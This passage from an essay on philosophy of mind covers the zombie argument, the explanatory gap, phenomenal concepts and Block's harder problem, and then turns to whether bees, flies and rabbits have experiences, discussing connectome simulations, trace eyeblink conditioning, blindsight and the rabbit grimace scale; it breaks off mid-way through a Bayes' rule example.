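Dualists can reply with what Cortesi (2026), in *The Conceivability Wars*, calls phenomenal essentialism, the thesis that when you think of an experience by how it feels, you can grasp what it essentially is. Cortesi argues that someone who accepts this thesis and also thinks that experience is nothing over and above the physical cannot easily say that zombies are inconceivable. So defenders of shombies do not start from neutral assumptions. Cortesi finds the thesis very plausible, but a materialist has reason to resist it. When you feel a pain, you know that it hurts, but it is not clear that you also know what hurting consists in. Cortesi leaves open whether the thesis is compatible with the view that zombies are conceivable but impossible.

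Perhaps materialists and dualists are stuck because they share a mistake. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (DeBrota and List, 2026) argues that both sides assume reality is a single objective world and disagree only about what it contains. Christian List gives the example "I am seeing a beige computer screen". Everyone can know that Christian List is seeing the screen, but the fact that *I* am seeing it seems to hold only from his point of view. If there are such first-person facts, adding non-physical properties to the objective world will not account for them. One alternative is to accept many subjective worlds, but that is a large assumption. Jackson set these facts aside in 1982 because he thought no information of any kind could supply them.

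### The explanatory gap

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, set out to draw a more modest conclusion from the intuition that pain could occur without any particular brain process. Kripke had concluded that pain is not a brain process. Levine compared "pain is the firing of C-fibres" with "heat is the motion of molecules" and concluded only that the statement about pain leaves something unexplained. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

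1. Before we knew what heat was, we thought of it entirely in terms of its causes and effects, such as making the mercury in a thermometer expand. The motion of molecules explains all of these.
2. We think of pain partly in terms of its causes and effects, but also in terms of how it feels.
3. The firing of C-fibres could explain the causes and effects of pain, but nothing about C-fibres explains why pain feels the way it does.
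4. So even if pain is the firing of C-fibres, the identity leaves an explanatory gap.

Functionalists have the same problem, because we can also ask why a state with the functional role of pain should feel like pain. Block imagined the whole nation of China organised to fit the functional description of pain. It seems possible that China would not be in pain.

Levine argues that the feeling needs an explanation, even though some facts do not. He accepts the gravitational constant as a brute fact, and physicists do not derive it from anything more basic. But experience occurs only in highly organised systems, and materialists expect facts about such systems to be intelligible in terms of simpler ones, so a brute fact about experience would not fit their view.

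Churchland argued that we can infer little from a failure to deduce one thing from another. Nobody can deduce from molecular theory alone that a fire will be warm, if only because the word "warm" does not appear in the theory, and yet warmth is molecular energy. A good theory has to account for what warm things do, but we cannot expect it to predict which concepts a particular culture will use to describe them. This shows that a missing deduction does not prove two things distinct, which Levine never claimed. It does not close the gap, because Levine wants an explanation of how experience feels, not a deduction of the word for it. He replies that anyone who objects that molecular motion does not explain how warmth feels has simply raised the problem of experience again.

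Levine also concluded that we cannot find out exactly which physical state pain is. Aliens might behave in every way as though they were in pain but have a hydraulic nervous system in which D-valves open where our C-fibres would fire. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, or it might be either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves. We could decide between these if we knew why the firing of C-fibres hurts. Without that knowledge, we cannot say how similar to us a creature has to be to feel pain. Levine did not conclude that materialism is false, but he thought this a very undesirable consequence of it. The only way out he saw for a materialist was to deny or dissolve the intuition about how pain feels.

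### Phenomenal concepts

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) uses the term type-A materialists for those who deny that there is a gap between physical knowledge and knowledge of experience. They hold that Mary lacks no factual knowledge and that zombies are inconceivable on careful reflection. Type-B materialists accept that Mary lacks knowledge and that zombies are conceivable, but they say that the gap lies between our concepts and that experience is still physical.

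In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 52% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32% non-physicalism. On zombies, 37% chose "conceivable but not possible" (the type-B view), 24% chose "metaphysically possible" and 16% chose "inconceivable" (the type-A view).

If Chalmers is right about water, type-B materialists cannot rely on that comparison. Many instead look for something unusual about phenomenal concepts, the concepts we use to think about our own experiences. Perhaps we think about a single brain process in two ways that reasoning cannot connect, so we seem to face a gap where there is only one thing.

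Philosophers have described these concepts in several ways:

- **Loar** compared them to the concept of someone who can recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. Normally you recognise a cactus by way of something else, such as the experience it gives you. With an experience nothing comes in between, because you think of it by means of the experience itself.
- **Papineau** holds that a phenomenal concept contains an example of the experience it refers to, rather as a sentence can contain a word in quotation marks. Before she leaves her room, Mary has no red experience to quote.
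- **Christopher Hill** thinks that we use different mental faculties for physical and phenomenal concepts, so we should not expect to reason from one to the other.
- **John Perry** and others compare phenomenal concepts to "now". You could know the entire history of the universe and still not know what time it is.

The aim is to explain physically why we find a gap, without having to close it. Call the special feature of our concepts C. For the strategy to work, we must actually have C, C must explain why we face the gap, and the physical facts must explain why we have C. Otherwise we have merely exchanged a gap about experience for a gap about concepts. Chalmers argues that no feature can meet all these conditions. He asks whether we can conceive of zombies that lack C:

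1. If we can, the physical facts do not explain C, since zombies share all our physical facts.
2. If we cannot, zombies have C. But zombies do not know what we know about experience, so C does not explain how we come to know it.
3. So either the physical facts do not explain C, or C does not explain our situation.

To support the claim that zombies do not know what we know, Chalmers imagines Mary's zombie twin leaving the same room. Zombie Mary becomes able to sort red things together, and perhaps she can think "I am in this state now". But seeing red is not like anything for her, so she cannot learn what it is like. Chalmers also imagines two zombies arguing about whether consciousness exists. He says type-B materialists and dualists agree that when people have this argument in our world, the one who believes in consciousness is right, but the zombie who believes in it would seem to be wrong.

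A materialist may insist that Zombie Mary does learn something, because she might have some other inner state that she knows about just as we know about experience. Chalmers calls this state "schmonsciousness". He replies that the zombies we conceive of have no comparable inner life, and one conceivable case like that is enough for his argument.

Chalmers gives a persuasive answer to Perry's comparison with "now", which might seem to help materialists because a zombie can presumably have thoughts like "now" and "this state". If you know every objective fact, you know where I am even if I am lost. But someone who knows every physical fact can still be ignorant of what it is like for Mary to see a tomato, whoever and wherever they are. So Mary seems to learn more than which state she is in.

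Carruthers and Veillet defend the strategy against this dilemma in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*. Murillo-Lara objects to the part about zombies that have C. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have. If a creature needs all our psychological attributes to be in our situation, we should expect zombies not to be in it, and the fact that they are not tells us little about whether C explains why we are. Chalmers can answer that the missing state is experience itself, and that an explanation that relies on experience is not the physical explanation the strategy was meant to provide.

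Chalmers thinks the best response for a type-B materialist is to admit that the physical facts do not transparently explain phenomenal concepts either. The materialist can then say that an experience simply is a certain brain process and that this identity has no further explanation. This position is consistent, and Chalmers does not claim to refute it in the 2006 paper. He claims that the account of concepts no longer supports materialism and only describes what our concepts would be like if materialism were true. A type-B materialist therefore needs some other reason to believe that experience is physical. Jackson's point about the causes of Mary's belief could be that reason, although Jackson, unlike a type-B materialist, thinks that what red is like can be deduced from the physical facts.

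## Does our uncertainty about rabbits and insects count against materialism?

When Jackson argued that Mary learns something about other people, he could safely assume that those people see red, but nobody can be sure that a bee feels anything. Biologists have studied bees for well over a century, and if feeling were a physical process, you might think somebody would have found it by now or shown that bees lack it.

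That argument fails, but it is easy to confuse with two better ones. One concerns what we would still not know if we knew every physical fact about a bee. The other starts from the difference between questions about bees that experiments can settle and those they cannot.

### What anyone knows about a fly's brain

Our not knowing whether bees feel does not show that feeling is not physical, just as not knowing what the sun was made of in 1800 did not show that the sun was not physical. Our ignorance could count against materialism only if we had the physical facts and still could not answer the question, and we lack most of the physical facts about bees.

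The fruit fly gives an idea of how many are missing, because biologists know its brain far better than a bee's. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of one adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. A companion paper sorted the neurons into more than 8,400 types. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Earlier maps of whole brains or nervous systems covered about 300 neurons in a worm and about 3,000 in a fly larva. A bee has roughly seven times as many neurons as an adult fly.

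Even this diagram falls far short of including all the physical facts about a fly. The team estimated that the brain has around 130 million synapses, so the diagram leaves out more than half of them, along with many weak connections. The images do not show electrical synapses, through which current passes directly from one neuron to the next. The diagram also excludes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of our spinal cord, and does not show how individual neurons respond to their inputs. For example, an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one, and counting synapses would not reveal this difference.

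People who simulate flies run into these omissions. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 simulated neurons from a map of the fly's brain and nerve cord, and connected it to a simulated body. Without any training, the simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of arenas. It reached only 18% after the team shuffled the connections, so the wiring explains a good deal of the behaviour.

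But in a living fly, a smell excites between 5% and 10% of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about smells. In the unadjusted network from the map, a smell excited 68% of them, and the team had to cut one class of synapse to 15% of its strength to get a realistic figure. The motor neuron for the escape jump did not respond to the neuron that normally triggers it until the team added the missing electrical connection by hand. Another simulation, in *The cyborg fly* (2026), has no neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how neurons respond. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), nobody had yet simulated a whole fly brain with even resting activity in every neuron.

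If feeling depends on any of these missing things, nobody could have found it in the diagram. A materialist should therefore expect us not to know yet whether bees feel anything.

The simulated fly also gives some reason to suspect that more facts of this kind would not be enough. You can learn how a fly finds fruit by studying how the network steers towards an odour, but it is hard to see how you would learn whether the fruit smells of anything to the fly. Adding the missing synapses would seem to give us only more facts about how the network works.

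### If we had every physical fact

In the second section of *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, between the story of Mary and the discussion of Nagel's bats, Jackson set out what he called the modal argument ("modal" here means concerned with what is possible). It starts from scepticism about other minds:

1. Someone who doubts that other people have experiences may be wrong, but is not making a mistake in deductive logic.
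2. So no amount of physical information about other people logically entails that they feel anything.
3. So there is a possible world with organisms physically just like us that have no experiences.
4. We have something that those organisms lack, and it cannot be physical, because we are physically the same.
5. So materialism is false.

The organisms in step 3 are zombies, and the remaining steps are the zombie argument. Some materialists object that they only claim materialism is true of our world, so what happens in other worlds is irrelevant. Jackson replied that the conclusion is about our world, because if we have something that our physical copies in other worlds lack, then we have something non-physical.

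Even so, Jackson did not rely on this argument, because some of his opponents sincerely denied that a physical copy of a person could lack experience. He called the intuition that it could "disputable because it is disputed", and noted that Robert Kirk, who had once shared it, now had doubts. Jackson was willing to accept it himself, but only as a consequence of the argument about Mary.

The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3, because people could once doubt that water was H2O without contradicting themselves. Since the sceptic is consistent, we cannot deduce experience from physical information by logic alone. To conclude that a world without experience is possible, we need a further principle, such as the one Chalmers later defended about ideal conceivability.

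In a chapter of *The Conscious Mind* on whether consciousness can be explained in physical terms, Chalmers (1996, pp. 101–103) argues that we know consciousness exists mainly from our own case, and that outside evidence plays a secondary role at best. He calls this an epistemic asymmetry. Suppose you knew everything about every particle and field in the universe but had never had an experience yourself. Chalmers thinks you could in principle work out how every body functions and how every brain produces behaviour. You would also discover that many organisms claim to have mysterious subjective experiences, but you would have little reason to believe them and might naturally conclude that it was all just talk. We do not conclude this because each of us has experiences.

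Chalmers notes that philosophers have a problem of other minds but no problem of "other lives" or "other heights". A vet can find out whether a rabbit is alive without starting from the fact that she is alive herself. Chalmers thinks this is because the physical facts about a rabbit logically settle whether it is alive. He argues that if they also settled whether it feels anything, outside evidence would be enough to find that out too. He grants that some things, such as memories, are easier to detect in yourself, but an outsider who worked hard enough could in principle detect them just as well. On page 103 he says that even given all the physical facts about a mouse, we could consistently suppose that it has experiences or that it has none.

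One objection is that vitalists said much the same about life. They thought that no physical account could explain living things, and they were wrong. Chalmers replies that vitalists mostly doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform functions such as reproduction and adaptive behaviour. They agreed that these functions were what needed explaining, and their doubts faded as biologists explained them. He also thinks that nobody can conceive of a lifeless physical copy of a living creature. But he says the hard problem of experience remains even after we have explained the functions.

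His reply shows how much the argument depends on this last claim. At present, people know a great deal about their own feelings and very little about anyone else's brain. A materialist can say that a complete neuroscience would remove this asymmetry, as Chalmers accepts for memory. Chalmers expects it to remain because he thinks physical facts add up only to structure and function, and experience is something more. Anyone who already accepts this will find zombies conceivable. The asymmetry makes that premise more vivid but gives it little independent support.

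Even if he is right about the mouse, his conclusion in that chapter is that no physical account can explain consciousness, whereas materialism is a claim about what exists. Chalmers describes many arguments for dualism as inferring a gap in the world from a gap in knowledge, and type-B materialists reject that inference.

### Ultraviolet light

Suppose an experimenter shows bees two cards that look the same to people, but only one reflects ultraviolet light. She puts sugar water on that card for a few days, then takes the sugar water away and swaps the positions of the cards. If the bees still go to the ultraviolet card, and she has ruled out smell and other cues, then they can see ultraviolet. Experiments roughly like this showed long ago that they can.

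Biologists can trace the signals that light triggers much further in the fly. Flies have three small eyes called ocelli on top of their heads, which detect changes in ultraviolet and blue light. Dorkenwald and colleagues traced the path from 273 light-sensitive cells in the ocelli to neurons that run down to the nerve cord. The ocellus on the same side inhibits certain neurons along this path and the one on the other side excites them, so a difference in light between the two sides activates them. The team suggests that this makes the fly roll its head and body to turn the ocelli towards the light.

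None of this shows whether ultraviolet looks like anything to the fly or the bee, and it is unclear what further result would. This suggests another argument against materialism. We did not need to know how bees' brains are wired to find out that they see ultraviolet, so our ignorance of the wiring cannot be the whole reason we do not know whether seeing it feels like anything to them. A dualist may say the best explanation is that the question about feeling, unlike the question about seeing, is not about something physical.

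The bee, with its ultraviolet vision, is in some ways like Jackson's Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes by a difference in colour that nobody else can see. Jackson defends Fred by citing H. G. Wells's story about a sighted man in a community of blind people, who ridicule the idea that he has an extra sense and treat it as just a knack for staying out of ditches and winning fights. Jackson thought that we would be making their mistake if we denied that Fred sees an extra colour. But we already know that Fred sees other colours and can tell us about them, whereas we are still asking whether the bee's ultraviolet vision is any more than a knack for finding flowers.

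The argument from contrast is better than the argument from ignorance because it does not assume that we already have all the physical facts or require us to predict what we would know if we had them. But it shows more about our questions than about bees. "Can bees see ultraviolet?" is about what a bee can do with light, so a behavioral test can answer it, but "Does ultraviolet look like anything to a bee?" does not seem to be about what the bee can do. This is a problem for functionalists who say that words for experiences simply mean functional roles. They can reply that having an experience involves many more functions than telling two cards apart, and that nobody has tested bees for all of them.

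A type-B materialist can expect to find the contrast. In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Birch (2022) summarises one popular version of the view as the claim that we can be "conceptual dualists without being ontological dualists". If reasoning alone cannot connect our concept of a nerve signal with our concept of how things look, then we cannot tell from a bee's nerve signals whether things look any way to the bee, even if looking some way is just a kind of nerve signal. Dualists also expect the contrast, so it gives us no reason to prefer their view to type-B materialism.

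### What animals add to the human case

Most of the discussion so far could be about people. Jackson's modal argument starts with a sceptic about other people's minds, and Chalmers's asymmetry applies to your neighbour as much as to a mouse.

One difference is that people talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers have tried to teach animals human-like languages, but that none has learned to converse well enough to solve the problem, and that this approach will not help with bees. Another difference is that some people seriously doubt that fish, octopuses or bees have experiences, whereas nobody acts on the theory that other people feel nothing.

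These doubts also have practical consequences. Birch describes experiments in which octopuses injected with acetic acid groomed the injection site until a local anaesthetic stopped them. They also came to prefer a chamber where they had received the anaesthetic and to avoid one where they had received the injection. Birch thinks we still have to ask, "But do they feel any of this?" He argues that the interests of an animal that feels deserve more weight than those of a similar animal that does not, so the answer affects how we should treat the animal.

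Our uncertainty about bees makes the arguments against materialism more intuitive, because it is easier to suppose that a bee feels nothing than that your neighbour is a zombie. But your neighbour is the better example for a philosopher who wants to refute materialism, because his brain is so much like yours. If you have experiences and he might not, the physical facts seem not to settle who has them. A bee's brain differs from yours in countless ways, any of which might explain why you feel a burn and the bee does not. Materialism allows physically different animals to differ in experience, so a materialist would expect us to have some of our doubt about bees.

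### Block's harder problem

Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, gives materialists a reason to expect some of the remaining uncertainty, though he did not write the paper to defend materialism. He thinks three views he holds are in tension: that experience is real, that we cannot define it in functional terms, and that it probably has a scientific nature.

Block's main example is Commander Data, an android from the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Suppose that Data's inner states have all the ordinary causes and effects that ours have. He has a state that works like pain, for instance, and makes him moan when he is injured. But his brain works on entirely different physical principles from ours. His behaviour gives us a reason to think that he is conscious, but we would lose that reason if we found, for example, that his counterpart of pain was a kind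 of process that, in us, regulates the pituitary gland without our feeling anything. So Block stipulates that Data's brain has nothing in common with ours that would be evidence either way. The difference between the brains is not a good enough reason to conclude that Data feels nothing. Block thinks we have no basis for a rational belief either way and, worse, no idea of what could give us one.

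The problem arises because the science of consciousness has to start with human beings and perhaps other creatures with similar nervous systems. A theory that covered very different creatures would need evidence about them, but scientists could not use that evidence without already knowing whether those creatures were conscious.

Block illustrates this with a law about human senses. How bright a light seems is proportional to its energy raised to a fixed power. Similar laws, with different exponents, hold for other sensations, including how full your mouth feels with wads of paper in it. If Data's sensations, or whatever he has in their place, did not follow a law like this, we could not tell whether he had no experiences or whether the law only holds for human brains. We would need to know whether he had experiences to find out whether the law holds beyond human brains, and vice versa.

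Block says that the same issue arises in a more complicated form with real animals such as octopuses, which differ from us in behaviour as well as in their bodies. Bees are a similar case. A materialist might suggest that pain is either of two processes, one in people and the other in bees. Block thinks that this could be true, but that we could have no good reason to believe it. We accept that water is H2O because it explains so much, including why ice floats, whereas an either-or identity would not explain anything in that way.

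Levine attributes all this to the explanatory gap. Block thinks the two problems may be closely connected, but he does not expect an explanation of human consciousness to settle every case. If certain oscillations were the basis of human consciousness, we would still have to ask whether creatures that work like us but without those oscillations are conscious.

If Block is right, materialists who think that experience is real should expect to be unable to tell whether some very unfamiliar creatures have it, so this inability is not evidence against materialism. But this defence is only partial, because if we ever became convinced that Data was conscious, Block says, we would have to choose between dualism and forms of materialism that we could have no good reason to accept. He considers several responses, including denying that there is always a fact about whether such creatures are conscious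 and living with the difficulty, but does not choose between them.

### Why we are sure about rabbits

The hard problem is as unsolved for rabbits as it is for bees, yet almost everyone believes that a burn hurts a rabbit. So our extra doubt about bees must have another source.

Block discusses a response from the philosopher Brian McLaughlin, who suggested that we are sure babies have experiences, even though they do very little of what adults do, because we have good evidence that they are physically like adults in the ways that matter. McLaughlin thought the same applies, less strongly, to rabbits. If we met a robot that behaved exactly like a rabbit, its behaviour would give us little reason to think it felt anything.

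Block agreed that much, but not all, of our confidence comes from a shared physical make-up. When two creatures behave alike, we infer that their behaviour has similar causes, and the shared cause might be experience itself, whatever its physical basis. On either account, we have more evidence of experience in a rabbit than in a bee, because the rabbit is more like us in both body and behaviour.

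The 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, which 22 neuroscientists signed, gives similar grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it states that all mammals and birds have the brain structures that generate consciousness. Even Lau's disagreement with the later New York Declaration depends on how to interpret particular experiments. Both sides treat the question as one that better evidence could help settle.

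A sceptic may say that our confidence that rabbits have experiences is just sympathy for an animal with fur and large eyes. But if we know no more about rabbits than about bees, both are equally good examples of the problem we already had in knowing whether other people have experiences.

There are two kinds of doubt about whether another creature has subjective experience. Ordinary doubt is stronger for bees than for rabbits, and researchers can hope to reduce it by learning more about brains and behaviour. Philosophical doubt applies equally to bees, rabbits and other people, and if Chalmers is right, no physical discovery could remove it. Only philosophical doubt bears on whether materialism is true, and a philosopher could raise it without considering animals.

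So the surviving argument is about what we would still not know if we had every physical fact. It is as strong for your neighbour as for a bee. To refute materialism with it, a dualist must still show that what we could never deduce from the physical facts is something beyond them.

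## How can experience be tested for in a rabbit, which cannot report it?

People can say whether they saw a light or felt a pinch, so the study of animal experience usually starts with people. An experimenter flashes a picture so briefly that a volunteer reports seeing it on some trials and denies seeing anything on others, then compares what the volunteer can do with the picture in each case. If people do something much better with pictures they report seeing, that ability is a candidate marker of experience. Finding it in an animal is evidence, though not proof, that the animal has experiences.

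Jonathan Birch bases a version of this method on what he calls the facilitation hypothesis in *The Search for Invertebrate Consciousness* (2022). It holds that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes a cluster of abilities easier to use than unconsciously perceiving it does. His candidates include linking two events across a gap in time, quickly reversing a learned rule when the reward moves, and connecting information from different senses. Birch wants researchers to look for the whole cluster in an animal, then check whether it disappears when they mask the stimulus in a way that would stop a person from consciously seeing it. He looks for a cluster because any single ability could have many explanations, while abilities that appear and disappear together probably have a common cause.

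The method assumes that experience has effects. William James gave an argument for this in 1890 that still holds up well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In general, our pleasures and pains fit our biological needs. For example, burning hurts and breathing does not. Natural selection could explain the fit, but only if pleasures and pains influence what animals do. This is a good argument that pain has effects, but we can't tell from it which of a rabbit's abilities depend on pain.

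In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed a different marker, unlimited associative learning. An animal has it if it can learn about new combinations of features, such as a particular shape with a particular smell, and not only single features. It must also be able to build one learned association on another, learn across a gap in time, and revise the value it puts on something when circumstances change. Ginsburg and Jablonka started from features that consciousness researchers widely agree on, including selective attention, the binding of information into a whole, and a distinction between self and world. They argued that an animal needs all of these for this kind of learning. They think nearly all vertebrates, including rabbits, can learn this way. But someone who doubts that these features are enough for subjective experience will also doubt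 that the learning is enough to show it.

### What people can do without seeing

Blindsight is the main reason not to infer experience from behaviour alone. Patients with blindsight can guess which way a line points while reporting that they don't see it, and some can do far more. Birch describes a patient who reported no vision anywhere in his visual field, yet walked down a long corridor and skilfully avoided the obstacles. If a rabbit did the same, most people would say it saw the obstacles. The sceptic in Birch's dialogue concludes that complex behaviour guided by the senses is no evidence of experience at all.

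Behaviour can still be evidence of experience despite blindsight, because blindsight is rare and patients do much less with what they cannot consciously see than with what they can. But researchers need to know which abilities survive without conscious sight, and studying blindsight is one way to find out.

Experimenters have obtained something like a report from monkeys. In *Blindsight in Monkeys* (1995), Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested monkeys that lacked the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. The monkeys could accurately touch the place where a light had appeared in the affected half of their visual field. But when they were given a way to signal that no light had appeared, they used it for those same lights. Human patients with blindsight similarly say they saw nothing. A sceptic can reply that the monkeys were only grouping weak signals with blanks, but their behaviour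 closely parallels that of the patients.

*The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (Fitch, Allen and Roskies, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained monkeys to hold down a button whenever they saw a face, then showed a face to one eye and a house to the other. People shown this say they see the face and the house by turns. The monkeys held the button, let go and pressed it again, and their recorded brain activity was similar to that seen in scans of people. Fitch and colleagues treat a trained press of this kind as a form of self-report.

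Comparing seen and unseen stimuli can mislead even in people, because the stimuli people report seeing are usually also the ones their brains process better. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham avoided this problem by masking shapes at two delays. Volunteers identified the shapes equally well at both delays but reported seeing them more often at one delay than at the other. Without such a control, an ability that seems to indicate experience may only indicate a strong signal.

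### Teaching a rabbit to blink

One possible marker of experience is learning across a gap in time, which researchers have long studied in rabbits. Psychologists have taught rabbits to blink at sounds since the 1960s. Weiss and Disterhoft (2015), in *Eyeblink Conditioning and Novel Object Recognition in the Rabbit*, explain that rabbits tolerate restraint unusually well and have skulls large enough for long-term recordings from their neurons.

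The basic procedure is delay conditioning. *Organization of Memory Traces in the Mammalian Brain* (Thompson and Krupa, 1994) describes a version in which the rabbit hears a tone for 350 milliseconds and a puff of air hits its eye during the last 100. At first the rabbit blinks only at the puff. After enough pairings it blinks at the tone, and the blink peaks at about the moment the puff is due. If the experimenter trains it with a different interval, the peak shifts to match. The rabbit looks as though it knows what is coming and shuts its eye in time.

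In delay conditioning, a rabbit can learn to blink in time for a puff of air using very little of its brain. A small lesion in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, permanently eliminates the learned blink in the eye on that side. The rabbit still blinks when the puff arrives, and it can still learn with the other eye. Removing the front of the brain does much less. David Oakley and Steele Russell found in the 1970s that rabbits could learn the blink after losing their neocortex. *A Longer Interstimulus Interval Yields Better Learning in Adults and Young Adolescents* cites an experiment in which animals also learned it without the entire telencephalon, which includes the cortex and the hippocampus. Most researchers think that human experience depends on the cortex. If they are right, and if rabbits are like us in this respect, a well-timed blink in delay conditioning is almost no evidence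 that the rabbit feels or hears anything.

In trace conditioning, the tone stops before the puff begins, so the brain has to retain something of the tone through the silence. Kim, Clark and Thompson (1995), in *Hippocampectomy Impairs the Memory of Recently, but Not Remotely, Acquired Trace Eyeblink Conditioned Responses*, trained rabbits with a 250-millisecond tone, half a second of silence and a 100-millisecond puff. They then removed the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need for forming memories they can describe. Rabbits that had the surgery a day after training largely lost the learned blink, but those that had it a month after training did about as well as the controls. So the hippocampus matters for learning across the gap and for keeping the new memory, but a rabbit that has known the task for a month can still perform it without a hippocampus.

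### Does learning across the gap take awareness?

McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues (1997), in *Impaired Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Bilateral, Medial-Temporal Lobe Amnesia*, tested patients with severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus and the areas around it, using silences of 500, 750 and 1,000 milliseconds. The patients were impaired at trace conditioning, although they had learned delay conditioning as well as other people did.

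Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems*, tested amnesic patients and healthy volunteers on both procedures and then asked them how the sounds and the puffs were related in time. The patients learned delay conditioning at a normal rate but failed to learn trace conditioning. Noticing the relation made no difference to the volunteers' delay conditioning, but only those who had noticed it learned to blink in time in trace conditioning. Clark and Squire suggested that trace conditioning could therefore be a way to study awareness in animals.

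The experiment was small, with four amnesic patients and groups of three to seven volunteers, according to graphs in Clark's *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*. But later experiments from the same laboratory supported the same conclusion. In *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999), Clark and Squire gave some volunteers a distracting task to keep them from working out the relation between the stimuli. Distraction prevented trace conditioning but not delay conditioning.

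In one of these experiments, Clark, Joseph Manns and Squire used the gambler's fallacy. They presented runs of up to four tones with a puff, or up to four without one, arranged so that a run did not predict what would come next. People still expected a puff after several tones without one, and no puff after several with one. In delay conditioning, they blinked most after a run of puffs, when they least expected another, as though the pairings had simply strengthened a habit. In trace conditioning, they blinked most when they expected a puff. This suggests that people's blinks in trace conditioning follow their conscious expectations.

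But the volunteers who failed to notice that the tone predicted the puff still heard the tone and felt the puff. Clark and Squire were comparing people who all had experiences, only some of whom had connected the tone with the puff. The amnesic patients are an even clearer case, because they failed at trace conditioning but could still have said that the puff was unpleasant. So an animal that cannot learn across the gap may still feel a great deal. An animal that can learn across it probably has something like the knowledge that people can put into words, which is closer to Block's access consciousness than to feeling. Such learning supports the claim that rabbits have experiences only if access is good evidence of experience in rabbits too.

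Other researchers dispute the link between trace conditioning and awareness. In *Conditioning, awareness, and the hippocampus* (1998), LaBar and Disterhoft questioned Clark and Squire's methods and noted that it is hard to assess what a person was aware of. Disterhoft nevertheless co-wrote the 2015 article on rabbits, which says that trace conditioning requires awareness of how the stimuli are related.

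Weidemann, Lovibond and colleagues (2013) ran a much larger experiment, with 166 students, in *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*. They told the students that the study was about hearing and asked them to match the loudness of a tone to that of one of several spoken letters. Fifty of the 100 trials paired the tone with a puff, and the rest had a puff alone or nothing. The 114 students who counted as aware of the pairing on a later questionnaire blinked at the tone more than the 52 unaware students did, by about the same amount in delay and trace conditioning. When Weidemann and colleagues lined up the trials around the point where each student began to expect the puff, blinking also increased at that point. They concluded that one learning system probably produces both the conscious knowledge and the blink.

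If people need awareness even for delay conditioning, then animals without a cortex, which also learn it, should be aware too. More plausibly, an intact person uses conscious knowledge on a task that a simpler circuit can also do. But the same may be true of trace conditioning, in which case learning it would not show that an animal is aware.

Kotani, Kawahara and Kirino (2003), in *Trace eyeblink conditioning in decerebrate guinea pigs*, found evidence that guinea pigs can learn trace conditioning without a working forebrain. The animals easily learned to blink when the silence between the two stimuli lasted 100 milliseconds. They also learned at 500 milliseconds, but they needed many more trials and blinked less consistently. Training them first on shorter silences made the long one much easier to learn. Kotani and colleagues concluded that the cerebellum and brainstem can maintain the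 trace by themselves, while the forebrain may make the learning faster and more stable.

If these guinea pigs felt nothing, then learning across half a second of silence does not show that an animal feels something. Birch's hypothesis is only that experience makes such learning easier, so it can accommodate the result. The marker would then be quick and reliable trace learning. This marker is weaker because animals may learn quickly or slowly for many reasons.

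### Patients who cannot answer

Like a rabbit, a patient in a vegetative state after severe brain damage cannot report experience. The patient has periods of wakefulness but shows no sign of awareness. *Classical Conditioning in the Vegetative and Minimally Conscious State* (Bekinschtein et al., 2009) describes trace conditioning tests on patients who could not report anything. Some learned to anticipate the air puff, and the muscle activity around their eyes grew as the puff approached. Healthy volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol did not learn. The patients who learned were more likely to recover later.

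Bekinschtein and colleagues suggested that these patients might have some conscious processing that bedside examinations miss. The result under anaesthesia and the link with recovery support this, although a less damaged brain could explain both the learning and the recovery. The patients could not report at the time whether they had felt the puff.

The evidence of experience is better for a few other patients. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Her brain scans showed the same patterns of activity as those of healthy volunteers who followed the same instructions. This is convincing because she seems to have understood the requests and chosen to comply, which a rabbit cannot do.

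### A rabbit's face

Tests of learning are little help in judging whether an animal is in pain, so vets look at other signs, including the face. Keating and colleagues (2012) developed the rabbit grimace scale while studying rabbits that had identification numbers tattooed on their ears. An observer scores each of five features from 0 to 2: eye closure, cheek flattening, nostril shape, whisker position and ear position. Rabbits tattooed without pain relief had higher scores, struggled and cried out more, and had faster heartbeats. With an anaesthetic cream on the ear, the rabbits reacted much as they did to a pretend tattooing.

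The grimace scale is useful for deciding when a rabbit needs treatment, but the numbing cream's effect does not show that the tattoo felt like anything. The cream numbs the nerves in the skin, so the signal never reaches the brain, and the grimace would disappear whether it expressed pain or was a reflex triggered by nociception. Patients in a vegetative state sometimes grimace too, and doctors do not take that as proof of suffering.

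Observers may also read too much into a face. Birch's sceptic notes that people attribute feelings even to a moving triangle in an animated film. The primatologist Frans de Waal warned of the opposite error, refusing to see any continuity between animals and ourselves, which he called "anthropodenial". Scoring the whiskers and ears separately makes observers more consistent, but they can still make either error when they interpret the score.

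### How much should a marker move us?

The following numbers are invented. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that rabbits have experiences, and you then learn that they pass a test of trace conditioning. Suppose also that 90% of the species that have experiences would pass, and that 30% of those that have none would pass as well. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is:

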